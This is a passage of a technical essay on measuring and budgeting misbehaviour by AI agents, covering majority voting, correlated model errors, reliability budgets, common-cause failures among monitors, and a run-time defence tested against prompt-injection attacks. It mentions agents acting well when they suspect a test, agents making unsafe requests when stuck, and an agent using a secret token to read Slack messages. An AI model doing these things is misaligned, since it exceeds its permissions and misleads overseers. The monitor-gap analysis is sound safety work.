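However, the effective number doesn't measure how often the majority is wrong. In the 40% row, ρ is 0.39, so no number of votes is worth more than about 2.5 independent ones, yet the error rate still falls to zero. The error rate of a large vote depends on the share of situations in which *p* exceeds one half, which neither ρ nor the average error rate determines.

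Weighting the votes better doesn't necessarily remove the error floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses yes-or-no questions where each model's errors depend on a shared difficulty and on its own noise, both following bell curves. It proves that even the best possible way of combining the votes leaves some errors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between the underlying bell curves is 0.5, the floor is 3.5%.

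### What the vote covers

Majority voting can filter out misbehaviour only in the outputs that the scaffold votes on. If each sampled chain can use tools before the vote, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaviour, five chains have a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of at least one misbehaving, whichever answer wins.

A vote on answers also doesn't check how the chains reached them. If four chains calculate a figure and a fifth copies it from a file it had no permission to open, all five answers agree and the unauthorised access doesn't show in the result. Voting reduces misbehaviour only if the misbehaviour appears in what the scaffold compares and no chain's actions take effect until the vote is over.

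### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that met both conditions. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER handles each move as follows:

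1. It starts a new call with the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks, but no other history.
2. The model writes the next move and the positions that result from it.
3. MAKER discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
4. It keeps sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
5. It passes the winning positions to the next call.

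With *k* = 3 and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, MAKER completed the puzzle without a single wrong move.

If a call is wrong with probability ε and all the errors agree, the wrong answer wins a step with probability close to (ε/(1 − ε))ᵏ. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is

(1 + (ε/(1 − ε))ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in 1,000 for short responses. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would leave a 65% chance of at least one error in the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three would reduce it to 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can work even on such a long chain.

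The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step therefore has one right answer that fits in a line or two, so the scaffold can count votes by exact match. The researchers knew every right answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose *k* before the full run. They acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test reliability over a long chain. More votes also raised accuracy in preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, where the system had to break up the problem itself.

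Meyerson and colleagues checked the assumption that errors are independent by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and found no step that was wrong both times. That rules out heavy overlap between errors, but a single step with an error rate above one half would be enough to ruin the full run. In that run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and discarding badly formatted responses removed some of these cases.

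One step needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers to that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and chose the wrong disk to move. These answers gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates, which helped the right answer win. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't cause errors in all of them.

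### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make similar claims for office work such as checking invoices, routing support tickets and analysing contracts. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. Their system breaks a job into small actions and collects five answers for each from a mix of cheap models. It groups the answers by meaning and returns one from the largest group. If the vote is too close, it adds more samples, up to 13 in all. For models that are wrong 5% of the time, they report an error rate of 0.11% with five samples and 3.4 per million with up to 13.

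The analysis states its independence assumption openly, and justifies it by the use of different random seeds and sampling temperatures. But according to the paper's appendix, the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". They are therefore what the assumption predicts, and can't serve as evidence for it. (For 13 samples, the formula actually gives 1.0 per million.)

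About 11% of votes were reported as close enough to trigger extra samples, which also fits poorly with independent errors. If each of five samples had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two or more would be wrong in only 2.3% of actions. Some of the close votes may have come from correct answers that the grouping failed to match, but errors concentrated in hard actions would also produce them.

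Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Their own formula for correlated errors is

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ*p*

which gives 0.4% with 13 samples, or 4,000 per million. That would still be about twelve times better than a single call, but it is more than 1,000 times the headline figure. Nor is it the worst case, because the formula assumes that the samples either all share one outcome or are fully independent. Suppose instead that the error rate is 55% on 1.5% of actions and 4.2% on the rest. The average error rate is still 5% and the correlation still 0.08, but the shared-cause floor is 1.5%.

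### Repeated samples from one model

Samples from the same model share its training, prompt and any gaps in knowledge, and measurements show that they also share many errors. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models whether proposed answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated each of 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and under the fitted statistical model no number of ratings would have been equivalent to more than two.

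Samples can also agree strongly on a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a study by Ding that drew 50 samples per question. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Reordering the answer options lowered the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. The 48% is only a rough figure because students ran the tests and didn't record the exact model versions. The paper also describes another study, in which errors shared by all 15 samples were no rarer in larger models.

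The evidence closest to agent work comes from *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), which gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents and ran each model ten times on each question. The agents could search and read before answering. The fourth column is a calculation that assumes the same error rate on every question and identical wrong answers.

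| Model | One run | Majority of three | Majority if independent | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 89.2% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 81.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path. A mix of easy and hard questions would also produce this result, since the runs in each vote all start from the same question.

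Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the four models, but it also discarded many right answers. Claude's wrong answers fell from 18.5% of all questions to 7.5%, and its right answers fell from 81.5% to 54%. That may be worthwhile for an agent that can hand difficult cases to a person. The filter still lets through consistently wrong answers, although the scoring overstated their number. Mehta found that about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on the hardest questions were correct but worded differently from the reference.

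### Votes across different models

Using different models should help if they have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using existing results from two public leaderboards covering 349 and 71 models. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

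Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than their names suggest. But this measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together.

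*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results of a majority vote among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting does not identify which one.

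The vote beat the average model, which was right 75% of the time, but lost to Gemini partly because it gave much weaker models equal weight. Correlated errors also mattered, since 15 independent models with the same accuracies would have voted correctly about 98% of the time. Some of the hardest questions show how models can fail for the same reason. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models to have learned about. Adding a sixteenth model with the same prompt and similar training data would help little on questions like these.

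*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in a panel of nine models that classified 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. A panel of models that checks an agent's actions for safety could have the same weakness.

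Majority voting ignores the reasoning behind each answer, so comparing that reasoning may recover some correct minority answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the points where agents' reasoning diverges and has a trained model judge which branch has better support. This raised average accuracy by about three percentage points over majority voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the method recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. The agents were small models with at most eight billion parameters, and the method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

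### Voting on the next action

All these studies measure wrong answers. To prevent misbehaviour, a scaffold would have to apply majority voting to each action before carrying it out. Some web agents do this, but the available results measure task success, not safety. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes a scaffold that samples several candidates for the next action and executes the most common one. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20, probably because votes for essentially the same action were split between different wordings.

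Vote splitting could also let a rare forbidden action win. Suppose 16 of 20 candidates are the proper action written in eight different ways, with two votes for each. If the other four are an identical forbidden command, that command wins with 20% of the vote. Grouping candidates by their effect avoids this, if the grouping is accurate. Requiring more than half of all votes before acting also avoids it, but the agent will then sometimes be unable to act.

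The attack results for GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough idea of how much voting could reduce misbehaviour. Suppose a scaffold could sample Sol's decision five times before anything took effect, then follow the majority. If Sol had a 3% chance of choosing the unsafe action in every combination of scenario and attack, the majority would choose it in only 0.03% of cases, a 99% reduction. With the beta distribution fitted to Asif and colleagues' results, the majority would choose it in 1.8% of cases, and the floor would be 1.3%. The alternative fit has a rate of 80% on 2% of combinations, 15% on another 11% and zero on the rest, for an average of 3.3%. The majority would then choose the unsafe action in 2.2% of cases (1.9% from the first group and 0.3% from the second), and the floor would be 2%. Under these two fits, a vote of five would therefore prevent roughly a third to two-fifths of the unsafe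 choices. These estimates treat each run as a single decision, whereas the real runs lasted about 15 turns.

A scaffold could also require all five samples to agree before it takes a risky action. In the example where *p* is 90% in 1% of situations, the forbidden action would then go ahead in 0.59% of all cases instead of 0.99%. The rule also blocks legitimate work, because an appropriate action that the model proposes 80% of the time would get all five votes only a third of the time.

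## Reliability budgets

The formulas so far convert a rate of misbehaviour per step into a risk per task. Before deploying an agent, an operator has to work backwards from an acceptable risk per task to the maximum rate for each step. A reliability budget is a limit on the probability of misbehaviour over a whole task, divided among the steps and branches where misbehaviour could occur.

### From a target to a rate per step

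Suppose that at most 1 in 1,000 tasks may contain a given unsafe act, such as deleting a production database, and that a task has up to 200 steps that could contain it. The union bound lets the step rates add up to that target, so with equal shares the limit per step is

0.001 / 200 = 0.000005

or five in a million. If the scaffold runs five live branches of 200 steps each, 1,000 steps can do the damage, and the limit drops to one in a million.

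An operator can return to the higher limit by isolating the branches and letting only one take effect, as long as the checker doesn't favour branches that contain the act. An operator who can't be sure of that should keep to the limit of one in a million.

The acceptable rate of misbehaviour per task depends on how many tasks the agent does. At 10,000 tasks a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows misbehaviour in ten tasks a day.

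This allocation keeps the task's risk within budget however the failures are related. At such low rates, it is barely stricter than necessary if the steps are independent, since the true risk would be 0.09995% instead of 0.1%. It is too strict when unsafe steps cluster, because the step rates add up to the expected number of unsafe steps per task. If an agent that finds a forbidden shortcut uses it ten times on average, each step could have a rate of 50 in a million and still only 1 in 1,000 tasks would contain the act. Counting only the first unsafe step in each task avoids the problem. A task can have only one first violation, so the chances of it happening at each step add up exactly to the task's risk.

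Equal shares can also be wasteful. If 190 of the 200 steps have no access to the database, they need no allowance, and each of the other ten can have a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also needs a cap on the number of steps. An average of 200 steps would be enough if the rate never exceeded five in a million, whatever had happened earlier in the run, but the longest runs may well have the highest rates. In the blocked repair tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, every unsafe request came after the agent had evidence that it was stuck.

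### How many clean trials it takes

If each trial contains the act with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* trials are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

A limit of five in a million therefore takes about 600,000 clean steps, and one in a million takes three million.

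At 200 steps per task, 600,000 steps make up 3,000 tasks. By the same rule, 3,000 tasks without the act show directly that at most 1 in 1,000 tasks contains it. Counting whole tasks supports the claim better because it requires no assumption about how the steps within a task are related. Testing individual steps saves work only if the evaluator can start the agent from saved states just before the risky steps. With ten risky steps per task and a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each, the evaluator would need to test 30,000 steps instead of 600,000.

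The rule also helps interpret a published count of zero. In OpenAI's test, none of Astra's 54,218 simulated turns reached the highest severity. If the turns were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such turns is about 1 in 18,000.

A test that allows no failures will often reject a good agent. The table shows several tests of the 1-in-1,000 limit, all equally likely to reject an agent exactly at the limit.

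| Bad tasks allowed | Tasks to run | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if 0.05% | Passes if 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 5% | 45% | 99% |

An agent ten times better than required still fails the shortest test one time in four. The evaluator has to choose a row before starting, because extending the test after a bad task gives the agent a second chance. An evaluator who plans for 3,000 clean tasks but extends the test to 4,750 if one is bad will pass an agent exactly at the limit 7.6% of the time.

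### When clean trials mislead

Similar trials give less information than the same number of independent ones. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on reading official chemical hazard statements from saved web pages. Each model read the pages for each of nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, which gives an upper limit of 3.3% on its error rate if the runs are independent. If every run on a given substance always has the same outcome, there are only nine independent trials, and the limit is 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective size of their whole sample of 267 usable calls between 9 and 267.

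The same applies to 3,000 test tasks if they are 100 repeats of 30 scenarios. If one scenario in 50 reliably leads to the unsafe act, 30 scenarios picked at random would include no such scenario 55% of the time, and repeating them wouldn't reveal the problem.

Evaluation awareness can make clean trials even less informative. If an agent always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in half of the risky steps, only half of the 600,000 clean steps are evidence about real use, and the upper limit doubles to ten in a million. If it suspects a test in 95% of them, the limit rises to 100 in a million. The evaluator can't simply correct for this, because agents don't always write down their suspicions. This makes Apollo's decision to put little weight on Astra's low rates reasonable.

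An imperfect monitor has a similar but milder effect. If it catches only 80% of unsafe acts, the evaluator needs 750,000 steps without a detection instead of 600,000.

A change in the mix of tasks can put an agent over its budget even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the unsafe act occurs in 0.02% of routine coding tasks and 0.5% of deployment tasks. With 10% deployment work, the overall rate is 0.068%, within the limit of 0.1%. With 30%, it is 0.164%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a reliability figure belongs to a particular group of users, not to a model. The essay borrows the term operational profile from software engineering, where it means the probability of each kind of demand in actual use. One of its examples is GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its expected score depends heavily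 on which kind of question a user asks more often.

The same request can carry different risks when worded differently. Zhao cites a study in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A test set with one wording per task would miss this variation.

Most safety benchmarks weren't designed to estimate failure rates for a reliability budget. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. A scenario with a password planted in plain view is a good debug test, but the failure rate on a collection of such scenarios can't be used directly in a budget. The number of problems fixed also doesn't show how much safer an agent has become. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the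 faults found each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

An evaluator can still combine the two purposes by testing risky cases more often than they occur in use, then weighting the results by their real frequencies. This works only if those frequencies are known and the test covers every important kind of task. The result also applies only to the version tested, which for a language model service includes the system prompt, sampling settings, filters and routing as well as the model's weights.

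### Failure on demand and integrity levels

Safety engineers have long set budgets of this kind for systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants. Their basic measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. If a second model reviews an agent's commands, each unsafe command is a demand on the reviewer, and a reviewer that lets one in ten of them through has a probability of failure on demand of 10%.

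The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives the bands:

| Integrity level | Rarely used functions: failures per demand | Frequently used functions: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 in a billion |
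| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 in a million |

The middle column applies to functions that are called on no more than once a year. Even in this column, a reviewer with a 10% miss rate would just fail to qualify for the lowest level, and a busy agent may call on the reviewer far more than once a year.

A budget per step can be much more lenient than it sounds. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds takes 360 steps an hour. At five in a million per step, it commits the unsafe act 0.0018 times an hour, or about once every 23 days of continuous work. That rate is 180 times the upper edge of level 1. Whether that matters depends on the harm, since many unsafe acts by a coding agent are much less serious than an explosion.

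An agent can't qualify for an integrity level just by having a low enough failure rate. The software company itemis notes that the numbers cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that wears out. The standard treats faults in specifications or software as not meaningfully measurable as probabilities, so it adds requirements on how engineers develop the system. Rausand calls these faults systematic failures, which have a definite cause and disappear only when somebody changes the design or the procedures. Most misbehaviour by language models looks more like systematic failure than hardware wear.

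Zhao gives a good reason to use probabilities anyway. Even a program that always responds to an input in the same way has an uncertain failure rate, because nobody knows in advance which inputs cause failures or which inputs users will send. Random sampling in a language model adds more uncertainty. On this view, a probability for software is meaningful as long as it comes with an operational profile. The standard's bands are then useful for comparison, but measuring an agent's failure rate within one of them meets only part of the standard's requirements.

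### Checks that miss the same things

Adding a second check should make a budget much easier to meet, but only if the two checks miss different things. Engineers call it a common cause failure when several components fail for one shared reason. The usual way to account for it is the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes as both the simplest and the most widely used. It divides each component's failures into an independent part and a part that strikes all the components at once. The beta-factor, β, is the share of failures in the second part. If two checks each miss a share *q* of unsafe actions, the share that gets past both is approximately

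β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unsafe actions. If the misses are independent (β = 0), 1% of unsafe actions get past both. If 30% of the misses share a cause (β = 0.3), 3% get past both because of the shared cause and another 0.49% (7% × 7%) by coincidence, for a total of about 3.5%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Past two checks | Past three checks |
|---|---|---|
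| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

When β is 30%, a third check barely helps, because adding checks can't reduce the combined miss rate below β*q*, the rate of misses from shared causes. To stay within the five-in-a-million budget, the agent can propose the unsafe act in up to 500 of every million steps if its two checks are independent, but only about 143 if β is 30%.

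The hard part is choosing β. IEC 61508 includes a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, different designs and staff training. According to Rausand, the answers lead to values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers in a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Those values would be far too low for a pair of language models. In the panel of nine models described earlier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two monitors each missed 10% of unsafe actions and their errors had that correlation, 4.5% of unsafe actions would get past both, which corresponds to a β of about 42%.

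The model is also crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component, so it can't represent a weakness that only two of three checks share. Rausand adds that engineers usually keep the total failure rate fixed when they lower β, which oddly raises the rate of independent failures.

Tunctürk and colleagues applied a version of the beta-factor model to their three readers of hazard statements, combined by majority vote. They couldn't measure the shared fraction, so they assumed a range of values. For substances with several hazard statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs and a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. They never failed in the same run, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such runs. This offers little reassurance, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With seven substances, that lack of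 overlap would occur by chance four times in seven. Changing the shared fraction from zero to one raised the upper estimate of system failure only from 6.2% to 7.2%, mainly because the calculation treated shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures, and that model had hardly any. The calculation couldn't represent a weakness shared by the two worse models.

The combining rule can also fail. The vote went wrong once, when a lost call to Gemini left only two readers and one of them omitted a statement. If the voting step itself failed 5% of the time, most of the benefit over using Gemini alone would disappear.

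A more direct measure compares the agent with its checker. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the chance that a flaw is both produced and missed as

(rate of flaws) × (average miss rate) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the situations that lead the agent into a mistake also make the mistake harder to spot. To measure the effect, an evaluator divides the checker's miss rate on the agent's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a monitor misses 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3 and the rate of executed misbehaviour is three times what the usual test suggests.

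Ghanem warns that monitors from two different vendors may still share training data, and therefore blind spots. The claim that models which write, defend and attack software fail together is still a hypothesis, but the ratio makes it testable. Rausand describes a standard under which a protective layer counts as independent only if engineers can show that it has no potential for common cause failures with the other layers, and few pairs of language models could meet it.

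### Reliability metrics for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries and turned them into twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness covers how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions.
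- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

One study tested 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation in a simulated customer service job was a wrong charge or refund.

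The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent with serious violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with minor violations in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score has the same problem because it averages over severity, and a budget for one specific act avoids it.

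Their customer service test used 26 tasks, because nearly half of the original 50 contained errors, and ran each one five times, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent broke no rules, the upper limit on its rate of rule-breaking would be 2.3% if the runs were independent and 11% if each task always turned out the same way. Even a perfect score would therefore fall far short of supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000. The metrics are useful for comparing models and deciding what to test next. For example, if rewording the instructions often changes an agent's behaviour, a budget test needs many wordings of each task.

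Zhao leaves agents to future research. Assessors would have to treat a complete run as the unit, count harmful actions along the way even if the final answer was correct, and include the agent's tools and permissions in the operational profile. Attackers are even harder to account for, because they choose inputs in response to the defences and so don't follow a fixed profile. A limit on the failure rate derived from failure-free trials on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave under deliberate attack.

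### A budget enforced at run time

An operator can also have the scaffold keep a budget while the agent works. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe a system called TAS that gives each run a budget of 20 points and assigns a cost to every step. For each action that the agent proposes, TAS does the following:

1. It samples 200 possible outputs of the action and scores the cost of each.
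2. It combines the highest costs into one number, using a spectral risk measure.
3. It compares that number with what remains of the budget after the costs of earlier steps.
4. If the number is lower, the action goes ahead. If the two are equal, it goes ahead and the run then stops.
5. If the number is higher, TAS rejects the action, returns to the state before it, rules that action out and samples another. After about three failed retries, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the run.

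A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the possible costs that gives more weight to the worse ones:

*M* = ∫ σ(*u*) *F*⁻¹(*u*) d*u*, for *u* from α to 1

Here *F*⁻¹(*u*) is the cost that a share *u* of outcomes doesn't exceed, and σ is a set of weights that rises with *u* and integrates to 1. TAS sets α to 0.95, so only about the worst 5% of outcomes count. Suppose 190 of the 200 sampled outputs have a cost of 0.5 and the other ten have a cost of 30. The ordinary average is 2, which would use little of the budget. The spectral measure is about 27, so TAS rejects the action even at the start of a run.

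Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents that use tools. Direct injection puts the malicious instruction in the user's prompt, and indirect injection puts it in material that a tool returns. The table shows results without a defence and with TAS.

| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
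|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% → 43.5% | 45.5% → 13.95% | 55.5% → 58.25% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.5% → 48.35% | 23.75% → 17.05% | 19.75% → 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.5% → 40.35% | 62.0% → 45.65% | 80.0% → 79.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.8% → 48.4% | 63.15% → 42.25% | 92.0% → 94.75% |

The reductions are uneven across models. Llama3-70B's result on indirect attacks is by far the best, while for Qwen2-72B a simple defence in the prompt, at 17.5%, did almost as well as TAS. The paper's text claims an average improvement of 70.25% on indirect attacks, but the averages it reports fall from 48.6% without a defence to 29.73% with TAS, an improvement of about 39%. On the AgentDojo benchmark, TAS cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.51% to 3.93%. TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent.

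Much of the protection came from the budget itself. When Pan and colleagues removed it, direct attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded as often as they did with no defence. It is less clear how much the weights contributed. The worst of the 200 samples counts only 5% more than the mildest one included, yet removing the weighting raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-4o from 40.35% to 67.5%. Such a small difference in weight could hardly explain that rise, so the comparison probably changed something else too.

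The main weakness is that the cost scores aren't probabilities, so a budget of 20 points doesn't correspond to 1 in 1,000 tasks or any other rate. Pan and colleagues chose 20 by trying budgets from 5 to 10,000 against direct attacks on the same four models.

The scores start from a keyword formula, which raises the score for words like "send" and "delete" in a tool's name, for personal data and for outside addresses. GPT-5 mini then adds its own judgement. Under the formula alone, sending a message to an outside address scores at least 38.9 points if the tool's name contains "send", nearly twice the whole budget, but can score as little as 6.5 if the name contains none of the listed words. The lowest score for a read is 0.4, so 50 harmless reads would use up the budget, and a task of 200 steps could never finish within it. GPT-5 mini's judgement may correct some of this. But its prompt template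 has an optional field for the attacker's goal, and if that field was filled in during the experiments, the scorer had information that no real defender has.

The paper reports 36.68% false positives and 3.93% false negatives for TAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but it counts every task the agent didn't complete as a false positive and every attack that succeeded as a false negative. By this measure, an agent with no defence has 43.26% false positives, although it never flags anything, so the figures don't show how accurate the cost scores are. In another test, adding random errors to 10% of the scores made little difference to attack success. However, random errors tend to cancel out over 200 samples, whereas a misleading tool name would distort all 200 in the same direction.

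TAS also retries after a rejection, which gives an unsafe action more chances to get through. Suppose an injected instruction has taken over the agent, so that everything it proposes is unsafe, and the scorer wrongly accepts 10% of those actions. With one proposal and three retries, an unsafe action gets through 34% of the time. Ruling out the rejected action may also push the agent towards a workaround. And because TAS returns to the earlier state, including the earlier running total, an agent that has just had three dangerous actions rejected has as many points left in its budget as it had before proposing them.

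## Designing agents that keep small rates small

The expected harm from a task is roughly the product of four quantities, and a design can reduce any of them:

expected harm = number of opportunities × rate at each × chance that an unsafe proposal is executed × harm if it is

Suppose a task gives an agent ten opportunities to delete a database, the agent proposes the deletion at 1 in 1,000 opportunities, and a reviewer misses 1 in 10 proposals. The deletion then goes ahead in about 1 in 1,000 tasks. Removing five of the opportunities would roughly halve that rate, and so would halving the reviewer's miss rate. But these quantities affect one another. A blocked agent may try something else, which gives it a new opportunity, so a measure that works well on single actions can achieve less over a whole task.

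### Fewer opportunities

In customer-service work, only about one step in six changes anything. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings or retail orders under written rules, to study how much those steps matter. They compared each run with a successful run of the same task and counted the extra or missing actions, separating those that changed something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only looked something up. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each extra or missing action lowers the odds of success.

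| Model and tasks | Fall in odds per extra or missing change | Fall in odds per extra or missing lookup | Success without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% | 78.9% → 82.0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 1% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% | 58.5% → 78.2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 55% | 2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
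| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 9% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of success of 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by 96%, to 0.16 to 1, lowers its success rate to 14%, whereas reducing them by 19% lowers it to 76%.

The scoring explains part of this contrast. τ-bench passes a run if the database ends up in the right state, so an extra refund almost always fails the run, while an extra lookup doesn't change the database. The counts also miss some errors, since an agent that cancels a booking instead of changing it has still made the right number of changes. The regression supports checking the steps that change something, but it covers failed tasks rather than misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how often those steps break a rule.

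The safeguard in the last column does check them. When the agent proposes a change, an auxiliary model describes it in plain language and asks the user to confirm. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before each change and drops old parts of the conversation that no longer matter. The success rates are for a corrected set of tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues found many errors in the original. On airline tasks, reminders without confirmation raised Qwen3's success rate from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation without reminders raised it to 68.7%, and the two together raised it to 78.7%. On retail tasks, using either one without the other worked slightly better than using both. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, has no user to ask, but reminders still raised Qwen3's success rate from 42.6% to 45.1%.

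A simulated user answered every request for confirmation in these tests, but a person who has to confirm one step in six may start approving requests without reading them. The agent's next action after the user's reply also runs without confirmation, even if the user rejected the original action and the agent chose a new one. A gate on changes also doesn't prevent harmful reading, such as Astra's use of a secret token to read Slack messages.

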